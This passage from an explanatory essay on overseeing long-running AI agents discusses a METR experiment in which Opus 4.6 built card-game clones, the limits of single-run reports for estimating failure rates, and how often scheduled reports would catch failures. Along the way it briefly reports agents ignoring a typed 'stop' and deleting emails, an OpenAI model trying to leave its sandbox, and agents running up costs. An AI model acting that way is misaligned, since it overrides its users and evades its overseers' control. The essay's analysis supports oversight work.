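A METR experiment illustrates that last concern. METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic asked Opus 4.6 to write simplified text versions of two card-based video games, Slay the Spire and Balatro. He estimated in a note published on March 3 (METR, 2026) that building either one to the same standard would take him two to eight weeks. He ran the agent in a simple loop with internet access and a limit of 60 million tokens.

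| | Slay the Spire | Balatro |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 26.0 million | 4.4 million |
| Share of the limit | 43% | 7% |
| Tokens the model wrote | 192,000 | 117,000 |
| Cost | About $20 | About $6 |

Both runs ended far below the limit. More than 90% of the tokens in each were text that the model reread at a reduced price. As a result, the Slay the Spire run used almost six times as many tokens as the Balatro run, but it cost only a little over three times as much, and the model wrote only 1.6 times as much text. A limit on total tokens mainly restricts rereading, so it is a poor substitute for a limit on money or time. The note gives no running times, but at 50 tokens a second, the writing alone would have taken about an hour for Slay the Spire and 40 minutes for Balatro.

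Jurkovic had expected the agent to fail. He played each game for about two hours and found both mostly playable, though many features were missing or broken. For example, Slay the Spire's map was hard to navigate, and some items did nothing. In July he examined that game again and found moderate problems he had missed in March. Most were problems that take time to surface or that only an experienced player would notice. He wrote that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection.

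A report during the run would not have revealed defects that two hours of play missed, but a sample screen after ten minutes could have exposed the clumsy interface that led Jurkovic to reject the first version of Balatro. He then wrote clearer requirements and ran the agent again. He also blamed himself for leaving one feature out of the instructions. With a run that costs about $6, though, starting again may be better than interrupting someone.

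### How often such failures happen

A single report can show that a failure is possible. After Yue's experience, developers cannot assume that an agent will obey a typed "stop". A report can also suggest a remedy by showing how a failure happened, for example that the bill arrived a day after the spending.

Reports of individual runs can't show how common a failure is, because people tend to publish runs that are alarming, funny or impressive and rarely write about routine ones, such as an agent tidying an inbox without incident. Developers also choose which of their own runs to describe. Jurkovic's note partly avoids this problem by mentioning the runs that went badly, including attempts at the full versions of both games, which had obvious flaws.

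Carlini's report does give a total number of sessions, nearly 2,000, and he saw an agent kill its own loop in one of them. If he noticed every such case and the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 360. That range applies only to one model, harness and project.

Engineers face the same difficulty with their own runs. If a failure has not occurred in *n* independent runs, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Thirty overnight runs without the failure would therefore rule out only rates above about one night in ten.

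### Which failures a clock would catch

A scheduled report has a better chance of interrupting a long failure than a short one. If reports come every T hours and a failure lasting d hours starts at a random moment, the chance that a report falls within it is d/T, up to 1. The table applies this formula to reports every two hours.

| Failure | How long it lasted | Chance that a report falls within it |
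|---|---|---|
| Deletion of Yue's emails | A few minutes | Under 5% |
| Repeated calls by the accounting agent | Under an hour | Under 50% |
| Attempts by OpenAI's model to leave its sandbox | About an hour | About 50% |
| Unneeded servers on DN42 | About a day | 100% |

These are upper limits, because the report also has to show the problem, and someone has to be awake to read it. On average, the report would arrive halfway through the failure, when the accounting agent had already spent about $25,000.

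A scheduled report could also have revealed that the agents were stuck on the Linux kernel. The hours that Carlini's agents lost to testing are the clearest case for giving the agent itself a clock. But the agent also has to act on the time it sees, and some models did this much better than others in AgentTime. Carlini's shorter tests worked without requiring agents to do this.
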